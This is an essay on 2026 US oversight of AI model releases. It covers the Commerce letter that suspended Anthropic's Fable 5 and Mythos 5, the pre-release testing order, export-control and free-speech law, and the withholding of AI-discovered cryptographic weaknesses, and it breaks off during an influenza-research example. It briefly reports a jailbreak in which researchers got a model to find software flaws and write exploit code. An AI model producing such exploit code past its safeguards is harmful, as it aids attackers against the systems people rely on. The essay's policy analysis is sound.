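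Any licensing scheme has to settle what triggers the need for permission, who applies, what the authority examines, how long it may take, on what grounds it may refuse, and how the applicant can appeal. An authority with no deadline can refuse a request by never answering it. If it states no grounds for refusal, the applicant can't tell what to fix. In 2026 the US government interrupted or delayed several releases of AI models while denying that it licensed them, and most of these details were missing or secret.

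### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to selected defenders, on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the rule would last "until further notice". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq.

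Lutnick had not ordered a complete shutdown, but his order led to one. Some of Anthropic's own employees were foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone.

The letter contained no specific reason. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.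 If that is right, attackers could already get everything the jailbreak gave them from other models.

Anthropic has a stake in this dispute, and the government has not published its own evidence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the letter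 went out. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account because administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Lutnick relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable restricted. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day.

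By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company had promised the government expanded early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some of these commitments extended existing work, so it is hard to say how much the company promised because of the letter.

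The episode had few of the procedural safeguards that make licensing tolerable. Kessler told the committee that other departments review licence applications but don't necessarily review letters of this kind. The decision to bar two models from the world market may therefore have needed less scrutiny than a later request to supply a single customer. An exporter ordinarily appeals a BIS decision to the under secretary in charge, who in this case was Kessler, a subordinate of the man who signed the letter. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies, though courts can still hear constitutional claims.

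The government has a good argument for acting fast. If the jailbreak had given the public the full hacking abilities of Mythos, a month of consultation would have been far too slow, and the developer of a hosted model can turn it off the same evening. Anthropic itself accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair statutory process. An emergency order could be both fast and fair if it lapsed after a week or two unless officials gave their reasons to a court, but Lutnick's order had no end date.

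### The executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed an executive order on pre-release testing ten days before the letter. In May he had postponed an earlier version hours before the planned signing, saying that he disliked parts of it and feared it would hurt American companies competing with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. AFP's account in Gulf News, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, cites reports that technology companies wanted 14 days and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that a voluntary review could become compulsory.

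Under the version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered, based on classified tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. The review comes before even a limited release, although reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

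Trump wrote into the order that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing scheme. That promise covers only the one section, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Lutnick relied on export-control law, which the order left untouched. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may be free to decline the review, but it has to consider that the government might then limit its model's release.

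Cooperating with the government did not guarantee protection from the other tools either. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still received the letter three days after launch.

On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with officials. According to a Reuters report on TechCentral, OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability in the coming weeks and warned that this degree of government oversight shouldn't become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing reasonable but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". This time the company complied without anyone publicly invoking a law.

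Putting the NSA in charge of the threshold also creates a conflict of interest. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, and he was talking partly about acquiring better technology for the NSA's own work. An agency that wants a powerful hacking model for itself may not be the best judge of whether everyone else should have it. The NSA's expertise does give it a strong claim to the job, since few other public bodies know as much about breaking into computers. A second body could check the NSA's ratings without repeating all the tests.

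### The unpublished August framework

The order left most of the working rules to a framework that officials were to design with developers within 60 days. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed sources, that officials presented the framework to selected companies on 4 August and did not publish it. A September Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that those companies could not photograph the final text and were partly relying on memory. The public therefore knows about the framework almost entirely through anonymous descriptions.

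Sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither term was clearly defined. One person who spoke to Axios in September summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the 30 days, employees would have limited access to the model, which would be stored in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

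The rules on storage and logs are sensible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems would attract attackers. It also notes that under a voluntary scheme, a major developer could stay out, the definition could be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem.

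Secrecy also leaves a small company that wasn't invited to the briefing unable to tell whether its next model is covered or how to prepare for the tests. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the rules could entrench the dominant firms, a few of which saw the rules first. Hiding the test questions may be justified, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify keeping companies from knowing who has to apply.

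The framework also leaves out open-weight models, and nothing in it is supposed to restrict an open model after release. This is backwards if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, since a developer can't take back published weights. The administration has some practical reasons for this. Its scheme depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, and as one lobbyist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it was never going to work on the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and Qwen. If only American developers had to wait, users might turn to the Chinese models. But that argument is weaker for an open model with abilities that no rival has published. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open weights.

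In October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown which models the framework covered and whether it allowed developers to share them with foreign governments. A White House official had earlier denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases. According to the Greek site Reporter.gr's account of that interview, the official said that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

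### The Accord and the reported vetoes

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. On 3 December they agreed on dates for putting it into practice, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, an independent committee of each company's board should also have met to review compliance.

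None of this requires a company to get permission before a release. The Accord may still be useful to a licensing authority later, because there would then be auditors who know the companies' systems. It also covers the internal use of unreleased models, which an ordinary release licence would not. But the statement mentions no penalty for a company that misses a date.

Three days later, VandeHei (2026) made a more serious claim in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writing that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. He also reported that the administration had asked companies to pause work related to their cryptographic findings, and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

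If officials have rejected unreleased models, the United States already has something close to licensing, and the White House's earlier denial was wrong or is out of date. But the evidence is thin. VandeHei gave no source for that sentence, named or anonymous, and didn't identify a model, company or date. "Pulled back" could refer to the cases already known, Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. "Rejected" suggests something more, but it might mean a formal refusal, a warning that persuaded the company to wait, or a request to fix one fault. The difference matters because a company can argue with a warning more easily than with a refusal.

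On what is public, the two American procedures compare like this:

| Part | Letter of 12 June | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two named models | A classified threshold for hacking ability; closed models only |
| Applicant | Anthropic | Any developer that volunteers |
| Examination | Not explained; a later letter mentions "diversion risks" | Government tests before release to trusted partners |
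| Deadline | None in the letter | Up to 30 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Not explained | None published, since officials claim no power to refuse |
| Appeal | Ordinarily to the Commerce Department itself | None published |

### How export controls reach weights

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had already sent Nvidia such letters about chips. According to the law firm's overview, the June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

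Sending a weights file to a customer in another country is clearly an export, because the technology crosses a border. American law also recognises a "deemed export", which occurs when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Letting a foreign engineer work directly with the weights in a California office is probably a deemed export.

Hosted access is much harder to fit into these rules because the customer never sees the weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access a slow release, since enough answers can train a copy. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though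 a patient engineer can recover something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable one.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which is that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This is more convincing for an answer with detailed weapon designs than for a recipe, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country.

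Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so a court may never have to rule on whether hosted access is an export. That uncertainty helps the government, because a company that depends on official goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, well above what most developers could afford. The rule exempted open weights, and the threshold was meant to rise as open models improved, since there was little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone could download. BIS under Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and the administration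 said it stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later, Lutnick had no category for weights to use against Anthropic and had to rely on a rule about military intelligence.

An export rule of this kind can burden a cautious, limited release more than a public one. Published software and technology generally fall outside American export controls, partly to protect the free exchange of information. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted hospital in Brazil, but apparently not to put the same weights on a public website.

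The exemption is also practical, since an order to the developer does nothing about copies that other people already hold. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could try to control the chips needed to run a large model, or the cloud companies that rent them out. This would slow a large commercial operation but do much less about a model small enough to run on a few desktop computers. The developer's decision to publish is far easier to control, which again makes it odd that the August framework does not cover it.

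### The options of 2024

The US government had considered a release rule for open weights two years earlier. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study the question. The agency's 2024 report set out three approaches, including one titled *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

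- The government could restrict weights by banning their wide distribution, controlling exports, requiring staged release, or making an agency approve each release. This might keep dangerous biological models from criminals and slow rival states. It would also hinder outside research and might push talent and investment abroad, and the dangers would remain if other countries published similar models.
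- It could leave weights alone for the time being, monitor what models could do, and build up the staff and tests to act later. That would allow a more precise response, but it would cost a lot and leave the public exposed if the government noticed a danger too late.
- It could accept openness or actively promote it through subsidies and government purchasing. This would help small companies and universities most, and give officials the least warning of trouble.

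NTIA recommended monitoring because it didn't think the evidence then justified restrictions. It also pointed out that a threshold based only on size can miss serious harms, since people were making sexual abuse images with models far below the 10 billion weights needed to count as a dual-use foundation model.

The recommendation was reasonable in 2024, when no open model came close to the hacking abilities that alarmed the government in 2026. But waiting makes sense only if the government prepares in the meantime. By June 2026 it had a testing centre that developers respected, but officials were stopping the centre from publishing and arguing about who should control the tests. The government then acted against Anthropic without a standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify action. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed one that would score a jailbreak on how much ability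 it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. A standard written by the companies would need outside review, but the four criteria seem right.

### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act does not require permission before a release. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to fix it, restrict the model on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained the power to enforce these rules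 in August 2026.

The main difference from the June letter is that a published law sets out the duties, the possible measures and the route to the EU's courts. The law also covers open-weight models that pose systemic risk, and foreign companies that want European customers. It may be slow in an emergency, and the EU can only keep a model out of its own market. Still, the EU has shown that a government can claim the power to stop a model and publish the rules for using that power.

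### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, meaning rules that stop people from speaking until an official agrees. The law's chances would therefore depend heavily on whether publishing weights is speech.

The nearest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court sided with him. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so it can be speech. They also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm time limit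 in some cases and no proper court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the appeal never produced a final ruling, although people often cite the opinion as settled law.

Another appeals court reached a similar view of source code in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. The judges accepted that most people can't read source code, but said the same is true of musical scores, which musicians still use to communicate. They added that the government may regulate what a program does if it has a good enough reason. A third court applied roughly that reasoning in 2001, when it upheld an order for a magazine to take down a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but allowed the order because of what the program did.

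Supporters of open weights think these cases help them. In comments to NTIA, the Abundance Institute compared weights to object code, arguing that both communicate information to a computer and that people have a protected interest in publishing weights. Mozilla made a similar point about source code. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their findings, which closely resembles ordinary scientific communication.

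*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that weights are mainly functional and that nobody uses them to communicate with other people, so distributing them is conduct. Rozenshtein likewise argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

The second view fits the older cases somewhat better. Bernstein and Junger won protection for code that people could read, and nobody reads 405 billion weights the way a musician reads a score. But specialists learn from weights by analysing them, so a court might well protect a university group that publishes a small model with a paper. Protection would be harder to justify for a company that privately sells a weights file to one buyer. Hosted access raises a different question because users receive only the model's answers. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its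 answers are "informational materials", which another American law protects from some trade restrictions.

A challenger might win the argument about speech and still lose the case, as the magazine did in 2001. Even if weights count as speech, a law aimed at a model's ability to break into power stations would probably have a better chance in court than one aimed at its political opinions.

### The safeguards a licence would need

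*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is good advice, because a court could strike down a scheme without them in the first lawsuit, perhaps while a dangerous model is awaiting approval.

The best-known list of safeguards for licensing comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court said a board could hold a film only briefly before either allowing it or going to court to ban it. The board, not the cinema, had to bring the case and prove it, and the judge had to decide promptly. In 2002 the Court required less of Chicago's permit system for park events because the city wasn't judging what anyone said, but the system still needed clear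 standards and access to a court.

A scheme for weights could satisfy both cases with a few rules. The law would state what kind of ability triggers a review, even if the test questions stayed classified. The authority would have a fixed time to decide, and would have to give written reasons and show any secret evidence to a judge in private. The authority would have to go to court to block a release after the deadline. The June letter met none of these conditions. The voluntary review has a fixed 30-day period, but no published standard and no obvious way to challenge a bad result.

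People who worry about security may reasonably object that judges know little about AI and that a deadline could force the release of a model before anyone has finished testing it. This risk is manageable for a hosted model, because the developer could switch it off if the government returned with better evidence. Published weights can't be recalled, so the authority needs more time before publication than before a hosted release. But the free-speech claim is also strongest for publication. Congress could let a judge extend the hold on publishing weights while experts examine the evidence, though the judge would probably want more evidence than a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

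## Holding back research findings

A government can order a company to switch off a model, but it can't make the company's researchers forget a proof. A mathematician who remembers the main idea of an attack on a cipher can often work out the rest, and a colleague who heard only a one-sentence summary might be able to as well.

### How findings get out

Someone else may also make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept his paper secret and did not publicly credit him until 1997. But only four years after Cocks's discovery, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method at MIT and published it. The method, named RSA after them, became one of the main protections for internet traffic.

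AI may shorten that interval. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A researcher had developed the attack with Mythos Preview, and a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by a different mathematical route. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that Anthropic's attack came from applying known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before. If other findings come about the same way, anyone with a comparable model and the same question could repeat them.

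AI may make less progress on some problems. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comment by Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, who thinks AI makes progress in mathematics partly by connecting fields that few people know well. He argues that factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA, offers fewer neglected connections because so many people have looked for shortcuts. His guess is reasonable, though he says he is not a mathematician.

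A developer that withholds a finding also has to keep its models from rediscovering it for a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Even announcing that a finding exists can help other people make it. Most attempts to break a well-studied cipher fail, so few researchers will spend years or a lot of computing power on one. News that somebody has succeeded makes the attempt look more worthwhile. Small details then narrow the search. In late November 2026, amid rumours of an AI breakthrough, a new group of cryptographers announced that it would review such results. Schneier had no inside knowledge, but he inferred from the members' names that they expected results about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, more than about symmetric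 ciphers, in which both sides already share a key.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The fullest public account of the withheld findings is a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic, dated 5 December 2026. The companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't simply patch them. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards cover encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers but should withstand attack by a future quantum computer.

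The companies restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their belief is weaker evidence than a working attack, and he does not say how much computing power they would need.

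The discovery has some confirmation from outside the companies. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. VandeHei says the private talks with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation took place in the summer, and that Google took part to a lesser extent. At least one other company, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, learned something before the public did. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but could not give all the details, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten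 the encryption protecting your data*.

Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. An expert who spoke out could lose access to information about the biggest event of their career. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, but it issued only one statement, late on 3 December, and named no algorithms. Soghoian found the NSA the most useful source of technical information, but many cryptographers distrust the agency. It also spies, so it could gain from a weakness that other people don't know about.

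Many people confused these findings with four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about them seem hard even for quantum computers. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. The papers and the withheld findings differ in almost every respect:

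| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they concern | Mathematical problems related to two post-quantum standards | Unnamed cryptography in current use, outside NIST's post-quantum standards |
| What an attacker would need | A quantum computer far beyond any that exists | Not disclosed |
| Present danger | None at the key sizes in use | Not "immediate and widespread", according to US agencies |
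| Outside scrutiny | A group of cryptographers, and now anyone | Governments, and perhaps experts bound to secrecy |

Anthropic's main lattice result is a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only when the keys are much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is far slower than existing attacks, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

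Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* cautions that some people mistook the government's later warning for proof of the rumours about Anthropic's papers, while others mistook the cryptographers' reassurance about those papers for a guarantee about every other discovery.

### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. In a separate release the same day, the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat" and told the operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

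The two texts are compatible because replacing encryption can take longer than developing an attack. A weakness that nobody can exploit today is still urgent if replacing the encryption will take eight years and an attack might take five. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies also expected AI with these abilities to reach criminals and hostile states. But few readers could have worked out from the texts alone that they were compatible, since neither named the weakness or estimated the time available. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

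The NSA's instructions were more specific than its explanation. It told operators to list every place where they use cryptography, plan replacements, and buy equipment that can switch algorithms later. It also told them to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance the same day.

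Instructions to defenders can also guide an attacker. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA's list of methods to remove included some that websites widely use. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common method based on elliptic curves. A rival laboratory looking for the hidden weakness would probably start with the methods that well-informed companies were abandoning. The announcement does not show that the weakness is in P-256, since that method was due for replacement anyway and the companies may simply have been careful.

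VandeHei's report that the government asked the laboratories to pause the research itself has some support. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA made this request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about it. On 5 December the two companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This appeared to confirm that they were still testing encryption, though they may have paused particular projects.

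OpenAI had handled another large set of results very differently two months earlier, in October, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Incorrect proofs were the main risk, and publication lets other mathematicians find the mistakes, whereas an attack on a cipher is dangerous if it works.

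Similar models can produce both harmless and dangerous results, and it can be hard to tell which is which. An advance in number theory may look harmless until a codebreaker sees a use for it. A developer that publishes hundreds of proofs at once therefore needs someone who knows cryptography to read them first, which is a lot of work.

### How long a finding can wait

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test for when to replace encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break it. There is a problem if

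x + y > z

Suppose a hospital has to keep its patients' records secret for 10 years after sending them to another hospital. Replacing its encryption will take 5 years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in 12. The last records sent with the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, but the attacker can read them from year 12, so they are exposed for 3 years. Records sent in the first 2 years are safe because they only need to stay secret until year 12 at the latest.

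This assumes the attacker is already storing encrypted records to read later, as the NSA says adversaries are doing. Nothing the hospital does next year will protect records an attacker has already copied.

Publishing the weakness could shorten both y and z. The hospital's managers might find the money sooner and its suppliers might hurry, but attackers would also learn the method. Suppose publication reduces the replacement time to 3 years. The result then depends on how much it helps the attacker:

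| Hypothetical case | x | y | z | Years of exposure (x + y − z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody announces anything | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Full publication, attack still hard to build | 10 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Full publication, attack easy to build | 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Warning without the method | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Warning that gives useful hints | 10 | 4 | 11 | 3 |

By this measure, publication helps only if it takes more years off y than off z. The period of secrecy x determines whether there is a problem, but it cancels out of the comparison. In the third case, records that the hospital sent in the 4 years before publication also become readable while they still need to be secret.

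The December announcement attempted the fourth case. The government and the companies wanted to shorten y by telling everyone to move, and to leave z unchanged by withholding the method. The last row shows that this plan is fragile, because hints that save the attacker one year would cancel the benefit.

The time organisations need to migrate to new encryption varies enormously. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. US government agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most valuable systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Britain also wants large organisations to finish by 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* attributes some of the delay to devices with cryptography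 built into their hardware, which owners may have to replace entirely. If the discoverers wait for the slowest organisation, they will keep the method secret for close to a decade, but if they publish once the fastest have finished, most hospitals will still be using the old encryption.

The attacker's time z is harder to estimate, and it gets shorter even while the finding is secret. A spy may steal the method, another laboratory may rediscover it, and chips get cheaper. A custodian that assumes z is 12 years because it hasn't told anyone is probably too optimistic.

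### Fission papers, 1940

Scientists have withheld findings before. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues not to publish experiments on nuclear fission, in which an atom's nucleus splits and releases energy. He feared that Germany would use the results to build a bomb. Several Americans agreed to wait, but the arrangement ended that spring when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published an important measurement and the others then published too.

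The war made persuasion easier. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, worked with the US National Research Council to set up a voluntary review:

1. An author submitted a paper to a journal in the usual way.
2. The editor sent papers on fission to a committee of scientists.
3. The committee consulted experts and advised the author and the journal whether to wait.
4. The journal kept a withheld paper on file with the date on which it had arrived.

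Printing the original date of receipt on a delayed paper protected its author's credit. Louis Turner of Princeton submitted a paper in May 1940 on using the common form of uranium to make a new explosive element. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported the discovery of that element, plutonium, in a letter of January 1941. The *Physical Review* published both in 1946 with their original dates of receipt. Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the delay did him little harm.

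The secrecy was incomplete, and the gap it left in the journals was noticeable. In June 1940 the same journal had published the discovery of neptunium, the element that turns into plutonium, and British physicists protested. That summer in Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reasoned that a reactor could make a new explosive from uranium. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, correctly inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. His letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans.

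A withheld measurement may have mattered more. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be usable in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. The fission scientists also had conditions that few others can expect. Experts were few, most feared the same enemy, and the end of the war gave them a natural time to publish.

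### Cryptography papers in the 1980s

The American government was less successful with cryptographers. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing the kind of work that, until then, almost no one outside the NSA had done. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, warned that publication could harm national security. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with him, and in 1981 the group recommended trying a voluntary review.

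Authors would send the NSA a copy of a manuscript before publication, and the agency would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. If the author disagreed, a five-member committee could give an opinion. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names suggested by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's opinion. One member of the study group, the computer scientist George Davida, opposed even this, because he thought the restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

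The NSA objected to few papers, so most authors published on time and kept their credit. The arrangement offered little to an author who agreed to wait, because it did not promise later publication with the original date, as the fission scientists' arrangement had. It also worked only if everyone with a copy withheld the paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, who had designed new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

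Secrecy worked better in another case from the period. In 1974, while designing the future US encryption standard, researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. The delay did little harm to users of the standard because IBM had already protected them, but designers of other ciphers had no such help. IBM's Don Coppersmith explained the history in 1994, by which time Biham and Shamir had received most of the credit.

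### Influenza papers, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed cases. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin were studying whether the virus could cause a pandemic. They separately altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human flu. Critics feared that the groups' papers would help someone start a pandemic.

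The decisions came in stages:

1. In August 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review both.
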